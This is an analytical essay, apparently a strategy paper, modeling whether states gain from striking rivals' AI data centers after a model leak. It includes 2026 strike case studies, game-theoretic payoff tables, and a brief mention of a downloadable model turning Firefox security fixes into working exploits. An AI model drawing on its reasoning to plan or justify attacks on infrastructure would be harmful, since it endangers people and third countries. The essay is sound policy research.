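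The figures of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imply that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If the target keeps up with new methods but cannot replace any of the compute it lost, it can still reach that level once the requirement has fallen to match what the strike left. The strike therefore delays the target by ln(1/r)/ln 3 years, where r is the share of its compute that survives.

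| Share of the target's compute destroyed | Delay in reaching a fixed capability |
|---|---|
| 11% | 1.3 months |
| 50% | 8 months |
| 75% | 15 months |
| 90% | 25 months |
| 99% | 50 months |

Even if Huawei's 910C chips were the only ones China had, losing all of those at Horinger would delay it by five to six weeks. The delay might be longer, because a large training run is easier at one big site than at many small ones. At the other end of the table, a target that lost nearly everything would probably rebuild before the four years were over. A striker would have to destroy most of a country's compute to gain two years, and then keep the country from restoring it.

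The same arithmetic applies to states that nobody attacks. A capability that today requires all of Colossus 2 would be within reach of a site of Horinger's present size in about 29 months, with a range of 23 to 38 months because Horinger's size is uncertain. A strike therefore delays only its target, while other holders keep getting closer to that capability.

These figures may understate what a strike could achieve. DeepSeek's compute figure covers its own training run but not the work behind the American models it allegedly learned from. If distillation accounts for part of the holders' compute savings, their compute needs would fall more slowly once developers cut off their access to those models. A strike that drove a country out of scientific exchange could also slow that fall, since the calculation assumes that the target still learns the new methods.

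How much a strike on data centers would achieve depends on the source of the leader's advantage. Some capabilities remain dangerous even after the leader has developed better ones. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download that model, so destroying large data centers would do little to prevent such use. But if the leader's strength comes from running far more and better AI than its rival, in weapons research for example, the rival needs compute on a similar scale to match it. Losing most of its data centers could then set the rival back by years. Compute therefore seems to matter more for the broad military advantage that would tempt a state into preventive war than for hacking.

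### What happened when states attacked data centers in 2026

Neither of the two best-documented attacks aimed to stop an AI program, but both show what survives when a data center is hit.

In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the attacks damaged the sites and disrupted their power. In September, AWS concluded that it could not restore data and resources that existed only at two of the sites. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions by using backups or copying data that was still accessible.

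The attacks may also lead companies to build less in the Gulf. The Emirates' plan for a very large AI campus is reportedly under review, and in October Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets again if fighting resumed.

Ukraine attacked Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, in October 2026 in response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The first drones hit a site at Sasovo on the night of October 7 and forced it to shut down. Yandex soon moved work to its other sites but warned that customers might have trouble adding capacity. An outside monitor found that Yandex's network connectivity had fallen to about 70 percent of normal, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*.

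A second attack, on October 9, disabled several modules of a Yandex data center in Kaluga. Yandex said it could hardly give a timeline for restoring the equipment, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). Over the following weekend, a third attack shut down a site in Vladimir. By then, Ukraine had hit three of Yandex's six Russian data centers, and the company described its remaining infrastructure as unstable, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026).

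Some Yandex services came back within days. Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026) quoted the company as saying that search, maps, taxi booking and mail were gradually returning, while its payment service still needed work. But Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reported on October 12 that the company had not managed to restore normal operation.

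The damage to Russian AI may last longer. Yandex's three supercomputers are in the data centers that Ukraine struck, two of them reportedly at Sasovo. They use Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace, so the Council on Foreign Relations expects the attacks to set Russian AI back further. It sees little effect on the global race, however, because Russia was already far behind.

Amazon's customers could move their work elsewhere because the company runs data centers around the world, most of them far from Iran. Yandex could move work only to other sites in Russia, and within days Ukraine had hit two of those as well. A target would be closer to the position of Amazon's customers if it stored copies of its weights and rented compute in countries the striker would not attack, and closer to Yandex's if it kept everything at home.

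## How does each further holder change the payoff of a strike?

In Bas and Coe's model, the leader has one rival, so a successful war removes the whole danger. To show what changes after a leak, the model below keeps their catch-up chance λ but lets several holders have it at once. It is a simple illustration, not a result from the literature. It most closely resembles economists' models of patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and the first to finish takes the reward. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) adapts those models to competing AI companies.

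### A lead that lasts until the first holder catches up

A leader earns 1 in each period it is alone at the top. Each of n holders independently has a chance λ of catching up in each period. Once one does, the leader earns nothing more from its advantage.

The leader stays ahead for another period only if every holder fails, which has probability (1 − λ)^n. It is then back where it started. The value of its advantage, V(n), is therefore this period's income plus a discounted chance of having the same value again:

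V(n) = 1 + δ(1 − λ)^n × V(n)

Solving for V(n) gives

V(n) = 1/(1 − δ(1 − λ)^n)

Let δ be 0.95 and λ be 0.2, so a holder takes five periods on average to catch up. With no holders, the advantage lasts forever and is worth 20. The table shows what the advantage is worth as the number of holders grows, and how much the leader gains by striking one of them.

| Holders | Value of the advantage | Gain from removing one for good | Gain from stopping one for two periods |
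|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.17 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A second holder reduces the gain from permanently removing a rival by nine-tenths. Suppose a strike causes the attacker a loss of 3, equal to the value of three periods of undisputed advantage. The attacker then gains far more than it loses by striking a sole rival, but loses more than it gains by striking either of two.

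The gain from a strike falls sharply once there is a second holder, because removing the only holder ends the danger permanently, while removing one of two only delays it. With two holders, the leader can expect 2.8 periods of advantage, and striking one raises this to five. With ten holders, striking one raises it from 1.12 periods to 1.16.

The algebra shows where the gain goes:

V(n − 1) − V(n) = δλ(1 − λ)^(n − 1) × V(n − 1) × V(n)

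A strike helps only if the target would have caught up in a period when nobody else did. The chance of this is λ(1 − λ)^(n − 1), which falls only from 0.20 to 0.16 when a second holder appears. The value of the advantage that the strike preserves, V(n − 1), falls more, from 20 against a sole rival to 4.17 against one of two, because the other holder could still catch up.

These results depend on how quickly holders catch up. If λ is only 0.02, removing one holder gains the leader 5.5 when there is a single holder, 3.1 when there are two and 2.0 when there are three. The gain still falls with each further holder, but more gradually, and a strike that costs 3 is barely worthwhile with two holders. The leader may also lose only part of its income when another actor catches up. If it keeps half, every gain in the table is half as large.

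The last column of the table is closer to what an attack on data centers could do, since a country can rebuild a large one in roughly two years. If a period is a year, stopping a sole rival for two periods gains the attacker 1.5, about a tenth of the gain from permanent removal. A strike that itself reduces the attacker's payoff by 3 would then leave it worse off, even without a leak. With ten holders, it hardly matters whether the removal is permanent, because another holder will almost certainly have caught up before the target returns.

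The remaining holders may also respond by working faster, since they have just watched the leader attack a state in their own position. With two holders, the strike gains nothing if the survivor's chance rises from 20 to 36 percent per period. With ten, a rise from 20 to 22 percent for each of the nine survivors also cancels the gain. Gan's model gives some reason to expect the opposite. Its companies race harder when there are more of them, so they should slow down a little when one drops out. But these companies are competing for customers and have no reason to fear being attacked next.

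### If the leader can win for good

The basic model fits the fear that a state's lead in AI gives it a large military or economic advantage, which the first successful imitator would end. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a more extreme fear. In its two-player race to AGI, the first to arrive gains lasting military, political and economic dominance, and the second receives a payoff of approximately zero. A government that believed this would need to stay ahead only until it reached AGI.

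Suppose the leader secures its advantage permanently if it is still alone after two periods. The gain from a strike then falls more gently as holders are added. Removing one holder gains 6.7 when there is one holder, 4.3 when there are two, 2.8 when there are three and 0.14 when there are ten. If carrying out the strike takes 3 off the payoff, it is now worthwhile with two holders but narrowly not with three. Two periods may be plausible if a period is a year. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field.

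This is the best argument for striking one of a few holders, and it assumes that victory would be permanent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that experts disagree about whether it would be. Some warn that superintelligent AI could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles. James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same three researchers, had already argued that a leader could lose much of its lead even to operations less ambitious than stealing model weights, though it called its considerations inconclusive. If that is right, no state can win the race permanently, and every state with a competent spy service is a potential holder.

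A leader may strike on a mistaken belief. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, but they think either might accept the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. A leader in that position might strike without considering the other holders.

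### One strong rival among weaker ones

The holders in the basic model are all equally likely to catch up, but real holders differ widely in compute and skill.

Suppose the target has a 0.2 chance of catching up in each period and five other holders have a 0.01 chance each. The leader's advantage is worth 3.6 with all six in the race and 10.4 without the target, so a strike gains 6.7. That is less than half the gain against a sole rival but more than twice the cost of 3. The payoff depends on the chance that any of the other holders catches up, which is about 5 percent per period in this example, so the number of holders alone is a poor guide.

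If the target's chance is 20 percent, the strike is worthwhile as long as the other holders' combined chance is below about 12 percent per period. One other holder with a 12 percent chance, or fourteen with a 1 percent chance each, would make the strike pointless.

This version is probably the closest to the present situation, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China and most holders could not use a leaked model on a large scale. After a leak, a strike on the strongest rival becomes futile only gradually, as weaker holders obtain compute or the amount they need falls.

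The leader also has to know which holder is the strong one. Striking one of the five weak holders by mistake gains 0.1. The holders that matter most here are also the hardest to assess, since a state secretly building on a stolen model would look much like one that has done nothing. A government that puts the others' combined chance at 5 percent when it is really 15 percent would accept a loss of 3 for a gain of about 2.4.

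### Harms that add up

A leading state may worry less about losing its position than about what each holder could do. Rendall and colleagues mention warnings that AI could let states or other groups invent new biological weapons. A second group that can make such a weapon is an additional danger, whatever the first one does. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a related question for its contributors, whether AGI will fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands.

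Suppose that the leader loses h in every later period for each holder that catches up, and that these losses add up. Removing a holder then prevents an average loss of 15.8h, regardless of the number of holders, n. If a strike itself lowers the leader's payoff by 3, removing a holder is a net gain when h is more than 0.19.

That seems to restore the case for striking, but only in a narrow sense. With ten equal holders, a strike on one removes a tenth of the expected harm and leaves the rest. The calculation is the same for all ten, so a leader with good reason to strike one has equally good reason to strike the other nine. This calculation cannot justify war against a single rival unless that rival is especially dangerous or easy to attack.

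The risk of losing control of an AI system falls in between. Every additional developer could cause a catastrophe, but one catastrophe may be enough to ruin everyone. In Gan's main scenario, three companies race at full speed and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure chosen for illustration and not an estimate. If each company contributes a third of the underlying hazard and the others do not change their pace, removing one company reduces the chance to 60 percent, and removing two reduces it to 37 percent.

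A common rule limiting how much compute all three put into making their models more capable reduces it to 4 percent in the same scenario. The rule does so much better because all three companies slow down, which gives safety research time to catch up. Gan also finds that when one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals also slow down, but not as much. For someone who mainly fears a loss of control, removing one developer is therefore a weak substitute for an agreement among all of them. Gan's model does not settle whether they could reach and enforce such an agreement.

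### Striking every holder

If removing one holder gains so little, the leader might consider removing them all. In the basic model, doing so would restore the full value of 20.

| Holders | Gain from removing all | Cost at 3 each | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 | 3 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 17.4 | 6 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 18.4 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 18.7 | 18 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 18.8 | 21 | −2.2 |

The leader gains from fighting every holder if there are six or fewer, but with seven or more it has no motive to strike at all. With two to six, it has some reason to strike them all but none to strike just one, so a modest leak could widen a war that it might have been expected to prevent.

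This result needs a good deal of caution because nearly all of the gain comes from removing the last holder. A leader that strikes five of six has lost 15 and gained 2.8, so it needs every strike to succeed and is worse off if it stops partway. If each strike has a one-in-ten chance of failing and the leader cannot try again, the limit falls from six holders to four.

The cost per holder is also unlikely to stay at 3. It could fall if one campaign against similar targets costs less than several separate wars. It seems more likely to rise, because holders that know they are targets have reason to help one another and some may have nuclear weapons. At a cost of 10 each, fighting even two holders loses more than it gains.

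This version of the fear fits a leading state that is determined to keep its monopoly and faces a few known governments that have each stolen the same model. It fits badly if the holders include the leading state's allies, which it is very unlikely to bomb.

### A copy that nobody can reach

Striking every holder no longer makes sense once the capability is in an open repository. Suppose there are three holders and one is out of reach. Removing the other two raises the value of the leader's advantage from 1.95 to 4.17, a gain of about 2.2, which is less than the 6 it loses by striking.

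Striking more targets does not help. As long as one holder with a chance of 0.2 remains, the advantage is worth at most 4.17. It is always worth at least 1, the income of the present period, so all the strikes together can gain at most about 3.2. Each strike costs 3, so any combination of two or more costs at least 6, which is more than it can gain.

A repository cannot catch up by itself, however, and the people who download from it may lack the means to build on what they get. The unreachable holder's chance might then be far below 0.2. If it is 0.01, removing the other two holders gains 14.3, well above the 6 given up to do it. Striking both is no longer worthwhile once the unreachable holder's chance exceeds about 7 percent per period.

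An open-weight release protects a target from attack only to the extent that someone beyond the striker's reach can make serious use of the model. Perhaps only a handful of states could use it to gain a broad military advantage. Anyone with a rented server may be able to use it to design a weapon or attack a computer network, but each holder who does so adds to the total harm, so the striker gains just as much from removing a holder it can reach, even if others remain out of reach.

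### Do disputes with more actors become wars more often?

In most of these versions, additional holders weaken the case for striking any one of them. Historical data seem to suggest the opposite. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) reports that a militarized dispute between two states has a 0.02 probability of becoming a war, compared with 0.15 for disputes with more than two actors and about 0.1 for those with exactly three.

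Part of the difference comes from the number of pairs. Three states form three pairs, and if each pair independently had a 2 percent chance of going to war, the chance of at least one war would be about 6 percent. That would account for more than half of the figure for three actors without any pair becoming more likely to go to war.

Another possible explanation is that wars attract participants, so a dispute counts as large because it became a war. Petersen, Vasquez and Wang (2004), in *Multiparty Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816–1992*, separated the states involved before the fighting began from those that joined later, and still found that multiparty disputes were more likely to become wars, especially those over territory. But important disputes may both draw in more states and lead to war more often.

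Gallop models three states that disagree about a policy, which he represents as a point on a line. The winner of a war sets the policy to its own liking. Each state knows the others' strength and costs, and any agreement they reach will hold, so his explanation for war does not rely on misjudgment or broken promises.

For example, three equally strong states might prefer policies of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the state at 0 fights the one in the middle, it wins half the time, so the policy ends up on average 0.25 from its ideal. With a war cost of 0.125, it will reject any settlement above 0.375. If the state at 1 attacks the state at 0, the policy ends up on average 0.5 from the attacker's ideal. With a war cost of 0.1, the state at 1 will reject any settlement below 0.4. No policy satisfies both states, so one of them attacks.

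Two states could not get into this position, because both would be comparing a settlement with the same costly war. With three states, each must prefer the settlement to war with either of the other two. That makes six comparisons instead of two, and they involve different wars with different expected results.

A third state can also prevent war. In the example, the state at 1 would join a war between the other two. The state at 0 would then face two opponents and would accept anything up to 0.625, so a settlement between 0.4 and 0.625 is possible. Gallop's simulations suggest that war is rare overall. It occurred in 75,051 of 6,888,000 combinations of strengths, costs and preferences, or about 1 percent, and was more common when the states' preferences were far apart.

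This mechanism explains little about preventive war. Gallop deliberately leaves out the commitment problem, and his states bargain only once, so none has a rising rival to fear. He also shows that the result disappears if the states are dividing something that each can keep from the others, such as territory. With full information and binding agreements, three states can then always find a division that all prefer to war. Much of what a leader in AI stands to lose, such as markets and influence, can also be kept from others.

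The mechanism might apply to a dispute over how far anyone may develop AI. A worldwide limit on training would be a single policy affecting every state, and some governments would want it much stricter than others. Gallop treats the conflict over Iran's nuclear program as this kind of policy dispute. But the number of actors in a dispute is different from the number of holders. Ten states and companies may have copies of a model while only two governments are close to fighting over it.

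The effect of adding countries is less clear in models where power shifts. In *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, Krainin and Wiseman (2016) let any number of countries bargain repeatedly while their military strength changes. They found that the number of countries had no consistent effect on peace. Their model is closer than Gallop's to the situation after a leak, and it does not support a general rule that more actors mean either more war or less.

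The number of actors may matter more for how far a war spreads once it has begun. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* (Nakao 2020) models a central state with an opponent on each side. If the two fronts do not affect each other and everyone is fully informed, both fronts remain at peace. But if the central state could defeat one opponent and then move its forces against the other, the second opponent may prefer to fight while the first is still fighting.

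For example, suppose a second holder has a 40 percent chance of winning if it joins the first war at once. Waiting lowers that chance to 30 percent if the leader wins the first war and raises it to 50 percent if the leader loses. If the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning, waiting gives the second holder a 36 percent chance on average, so it does better to join at once. This is a danger for a leader that plans to strike several holders in turn, because each has reason to fight before its turn comes.

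Nakao's second opponent needs no treaty with the first, but in practice treaties seem to matter a great deal. *Alliances as a necessary condition of multiparty wars* (2016) concludes that wars between 1816 and 2007 rarely grew beyond two parties without alliance ties. Holders that have only a downloaded file in common may well not defend one another, while an attack on a member of an alliance could bring in states that have no advanced AI.

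## If several states want a rival stopped, which of them strikes?

A leader that decides alone only has to judge whether a strike is worthwhile. If several governments fear the same rival, each can also hope that another will strike.

When one state cripples a rival's AI program, every state that feared the rival becomes safer, including those that did nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because the striker cannot exclude the others from it and one state's safety does not reduce another's. The striker bears most of the burden, because it has to fight the war and is the obvious target for retaliation. The others can free-ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving the strike to someone else.

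Governments have long faced this problem with terrorism. *The evolutionary game of pressure (or interference), resistance and collaboration* (2014) repeats the usual view that an attack on a terrorist group is a pure public good, because a weaker group is less of a threat to all its potential victims. But according to *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (Choi, 2021), many countries prefer to guard their own territory, even though joint attacks would bring them more in total. Airport security, for example, mainly protects the country that pays for it. A government that fears an AI rival can similarly spend its money on securing its own networks and model weights.

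A strike can also harm bystanders. Attacks on terrorists may create new grievances and recruits. A war between AI powers could interrupt everyone's chip supply, and retaliation may hit third countries, as when Iran struck data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain. A strike is therefore a public good only among states that fear the rival more than the war.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this kind of problem as a simple game. Each of N players, here the states that could strike, decides without knowing what the others will do. A single strike is enough for all N players to gain U, but each state that strikes loses K, which is less than U.

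| | Someone else strikes | Nobody else strikes |
|---|---|---|
| This state strikes | U − K | U − K |
| This state abstains | U | 0 |

A state does best to strike if no other state will, and otherwise to abstain. With N states, the game has N stable outcomes in which exactly one state strikes, but it does not determine which state that is. If the states are identical and cannot coordinate, it is natural to look for an outcome in which each abstains with the same probability q.

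A state will leave its choice to chance only if striking and abstaining are worth the same to it. Striking earns U − K for certain. Abstaining earns U unless all N − 1 others abstain as well, which happens with probability q^(N − 1). This gives

U − K = U(1 − q^(N − 1))

Let r be K/U, the ratio of cost to benefit. Then each state abstains with probability

q = r^(1/(N − 1))

and the chance that nobody strikes is

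q^N = r^(N/(N − 1))

For a strike that costs half of what it gains each state, r is 0.5:

| Possible strikers | Chance that a given state strikes | Chance that nobody strikes | Chance that more than one strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 21% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 18% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 17% |

A state that faced the rival alone would certainly strike, but when five states are in the same position, there is a 42 percent chance that none of them does. That chance rises with N but never exceeds r. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) finds a similar limit for passersby who could rescue an injured person. A greater danger raises U, which lowers r and makes inaction less likely. If r is 0.2, the chance that none of five states strikes is 13 percent.

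Each state can expect U − K on average, the same as if it struck alone, so it gains nothing from there being other states that could strike. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, found that larger groups still fail more often when only one of the volunteers has to carry out the task, so fear of a wasted second strike is not the main cause of their failure to act.

These probabilities are best read as each government's uncertainty about the others, since governments don't decide on war at random. The experiments reviewed in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) support only part of the theory. People volunteered less in larger groups, as it predicts, but those groups usually did not fail more often.

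One explanation is that some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put people in groups of two to eight and gave all but one member of each group a $10 bonus. Anyone with a bonus could volunteer to give up a small sum, and the member without one would then receive $10 minus that sum. Only the first volunteer paid. Depending on the version, between 15 and 36 percent volunteered immediately instead of waiting to see whether someone else would.

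If 15 percent of governments were eager volunteers, a group of five threatened states would include at least one of them 56 percent of the time. Very few governments would probably be eager to volunteer for a war with a major power, even though a government might well want a reputation for acting when others hesitate. Volunteers in the experiment gave up at most $4. When the price rose from $1 to $4, the share of people who would rather leave the deed undone than do it themselves roughly doubled, to about 40 percent.

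### When free-riding is no longer the problem

The volunteer's dilemma arises only if a single state would gain more than it would lose by striking alone. Each additional holder of the capability reduces that gain, U, but not the loss, K.

Suppose five allied states share the lead in the basic n-holder model, with a 20 percent catch-up chance for each outside holder and a cost of 3 to the state that removes one for good. The five are then in this position:

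| Outside holders | Gain to each state from removing one | Gain to all five together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 | 79 | Each would strike if it thought nobody else would |
| 2 | 1.6 | 8 | Nobody strikes alone, but all would gain if they shared the cost |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | The joint gain barely covers the cost |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.9 | The strike is a loss even for the five together |

With one outside holder, r is 0.19, and the chance that nobody acts is about 13 percent. With two, a state would lose by striking even if it knew that no other state would act. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Choi also finds in counter-terrorism. Each state does better by abstaining whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they shared the burden. With five holders, striking would not be worthwhile even if the states shared the burden.

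The change is less abrupt if the leading states can make their advantage permanent by staying ahead for two periods. The chance that none of the five states strikes is then 37 percent with one outside holder, 64 percent with two and 100 percent with three.

These cases look the same from the outside because in each, several frightened governments do nothing. The difference matters to anyone who wants them to act, since an agreement to share the burden of a strike can help only if the strike is worth the total burden.

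### Unequal stakes

Real states are not identical. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained why the largest member of an alliance tends to pay more than its share. It gains so much from the common defense that it would provide much of it alone, and the smaller members, knowing this, contribute less. They found that NATO's larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defense.

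If a strike would benefit the United States by 10 and each of four allies by 2, with a loss of 3 to whoever carried it out, there is no dilemma about who acts. The allies would be worse off striking alone, so everyone expects either the United States to strike or nobody to. Few states could carry out a large attack in any case. Karl Mueller, writing for Perry World House and RAND, notes that very few can bomb AI facilities in the United States, and much the same is presumably true of China.

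The dilemma returns if two capable states would each gain from striking alone. Let r be 0.2 for the state with more at stake and 0.5 for the other. If both leave the decision to chance, Diekmann's equations oddly have the first state abstain half the time and the second only 20 percent of the time, because each state's probability has to leave the other indifferent between striking and abstaining. Governments are unlikely to behave like this. It seems more natural for both to expect the state with more at stake to act.

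### Waiting for someone else

In Diekmann's model, states choose once and at the same time, but actual governments can watch one another for months before striking. Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-Slaying and Ballroom Dancing*, studied a group that needs one volunteer and in which each member knows only how much it would itself lose by acting. Everyone waits, hoping that somebody who would lose less will act first. The member who would lose least eventually acts, but the whole group remains in danger until then.

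States delay because they don't know how much the others would lose by striking. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) cites an earlier result that the best-placed player volunteers at once if the players' losses from volunteering differ and everyone knows them. However, *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) found that a larger group may be more likely to get a volunteer if its members are sufficiently unsure of one another's losses. A larger group is more likely to include someone who would lose little by volunteering.

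Waiting is more dangerous if the rival may catch up meanwhile. Suppose N identical states can strike at any moment, and a strike is useless once the rival has caught up. Each state weighs the risk of waiting too long against the chance that another state will save it the cost. The probability that someone strikes in time is then

N(1 − r)/(N − r)

With r at 0.5, this is 67 percent for two states and 56 percent for five. If the rival catches up at a rate of 20 percent a year, a strike by one of five states comes on average after 2.2 years, if it comes at all. By then another holder may well have caught up, so even a strike that does happen loses much of its benefit.

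Political scientists call this buck-passing. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder asked why the European powers rushed to support their allies in 1914 but left one another to deal with Hitler in the 1930s. They argued that beliefs about warfare had changed. Before 1914, governments thought that attackers had the advantage and that an ally could be defeated within weeks. In the 1930s, they thought defenders had the advantage, so they expected other states to hold out long enough for them to join late.

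A government that expects the first state with AGI to dominate all the others is more like the governments of 1914, because it may not get another chance to stop its rival. If it instead expects imitators to catch up soon, it can more safely let another state take the risk of striking. A leak makes fast imitation more plausible, so it probably encourages buck-passing.

The order in which states decide also matters. *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes* (Konrad 2024) models states or other players who fear raids and decide separately whether to neutralize the raiders. In the model, the fewest raids occur when the least attractive targets decide first and the most attractive decide last. If that carries over to AI, the states with the least to fear should commit first. That is hard to arrange, since the most frightened government usually has the greatest reason to hurry.

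### What bystanders gain from a war

A bystander that avoids the losses of a war may also come out of it stronger. In *Preventive War and the Balance of Power* (1987), Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook analyzed several states whose resources grow at different rates. Each state in such a system cares about how much it has compared with the others, so two states that fight can strengthen a third.

For example, suppose the world has 100 units of resources, and three states hold 40, 35 and 25 of them. If the first two fight and each loses 10 units, a quarter of what the larger one had, they are left with 30 and 25. The third still has 25, which is now 31 percent of the total and as much as the second has. The strongest state may therefore hesitate to strike even a rival it could beat.

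A bystander that also has the leaked capability gains more. Suppose two holders each have a 20 percent chance per period of catching up with the leader. Each has a 44 percent chance of catching up before the other, and there is an 11 percent chance that they catch up in the same period. If the leader destroys one program, the other holder is certain to be first, provided it keeps trying and the leader does not attack it too. That holder therefore has good reason to welcome the war, and perhaps to pass on alarming intelligence about its competitor.

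Niou and Ordeshook also found that preventive war is only one of several ways a coalition can respond to a state that is growing faster than the rest. The coalition could, for instance, make the growing state share its gains. A government may therefore be wrong when it presents war as the only alternative to being overtaken.

### When governments judge the danger differently

Free-riding may lead to too few states striking. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the opposing argument the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all, and each decides on its own judgment, the actor most optimistic about it decides for everyone. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one greatly overestimates the benefit.

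Suppose a strike would leave each state worse off by 1 unit. Each government estimates the strike's value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and strikes if its estimate is positive. A single government would strike by mistake 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one government does so is 29 percent with two governments, 58 percent with five and 82 percent with ten.

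A leak probably makes these errors larger, because judging what each holder has done with a copied file is harder than counting missiles. If their standard deviation doubles, the chance that at least one of five governments strikes by mistake rises from 58 to 84 percent.

Both arguments can be right, because they start from different assumptions. In Diekmann's game, everyone agrees that a strike would help, and each state hopes another will bear the burden. In the unilateralist's curse, governments disagree about whether a strike would help, and those that favor it do not wait for others. A government that is sure of the danger may still leave an expensive war to another state, so the curse seems weaker for large attacks. Only a few states could carry out such attacks anyway.

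It seems stronger for sabotage and cyberattacks, because more states can attempt them and each faces lighter consequences if it can hide its part. Mueller warns that threats of retaliation may not deter an attacker that expects to remain unidentified, though he adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that actors in this position take account of one another's judgment, for example by deciding together. How much this helps depends on the voting rule. Consider five governments with independent errors of the original size, facing either a harmful strike or one that would bring each of them a benefit of 1:

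| Rule for striking | Chance of carrying out the harmful strike | Chance of carrying out the beneficial strike |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government may strike | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Three of the five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Majority rule does well only when the states' errors are independent, and allied governments often read the same intelligence. If all five rely on the same report and would make the same error, the chance of a harmful strike is 16 percent under every rule.

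The coalition's decision rule also affects whether it can deter a rival without fighting. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), an adversary attacks a coalition if the probability that its members respond is less than B/(B + C), where B is the adversary's gain from an unanswered attack and C is its loss if the coalition responds. If B and C are equal, the coalition must respond at least half the time to deter an attack. A coalition that needs unanimity and responds only 42 percent of the time would fail, while one that needs a majority would succeed. The same reasoning applies to a joint threat to strike any state that trains a forbidden model.

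### Sharing the cost

The threatened states could pay one member of the group to strike. In the example of the five allied states facing two outside holders, a strike gains each ally 1.6 and costs the striker 3. If the other four each pay the striker 0.6, each of the five comes out ahead by 1. Such payments are possible, since other governments covered most of the American military's costs in the war that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

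Choi argues that countries that oppose terrorism can make such agreements because they already have close economic and political ties. His solution depends on a binding agreement. Otherwise, each state would prefer that the others pay, since the payments are themselves a public good. The payers may also break their word once the rival is gone. Money also does little to compensate a government that expects missiles to hit its cities.

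The states could instead strike together and reduce the loss to each. In the model of Amir and colleagues, where success is worth 1 to every player, a lone volunteer loses c, two volunteers lose c² each, three lose c³ each, and so on. If c is 0.5, the chance that none of five states acts falls from 42 percent in Diekmann's game to 20 percent. If c is 0.2, the chance falls from 13 percent to 0.2 percent. When c is low enough, large groups are more likely to act than small ones.

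They give naval patrols against pirates as an example, since each country has less sea to guard when others join. The burden of fighting a major AI power probably would not shrink so quickly. Several air forces fighting together may lose fewer planes in total, but a rival with enough missiles can retaliate against each of their countries.

In the five-state example, payments and joint attacks can make a strike worthwhile with two holders, or perhaps three, but not with five, because the total gain is then only 0.9. If people working from an open repository are as likely to catch up as a state, the repository counts toward that limit of two or three holders. A government could also pay a company to withdraw its model, but others would still have their copies and could release them again.

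### Forming an alliance against the rival

A formal alliance might settle in advance what each state will do, but the rival can see the alliance forming and may attack before it is ready. *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (Benson and Smith, 2021) models two prospective allies and their common opponent, and in this model it is the opponent that has a motive for preventive war.

In each period the allies try to complete the alliance, and they succeed with probability s. Success permanently worsens the opponent's prospects in a war, from a share w of the disputed stake to a smaller share w′. Until then, the allies can offer the opponent concessions to keep the peace. No concession is large enough if

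s > (1 − δ)(1 − w)/(δ(w − w′))

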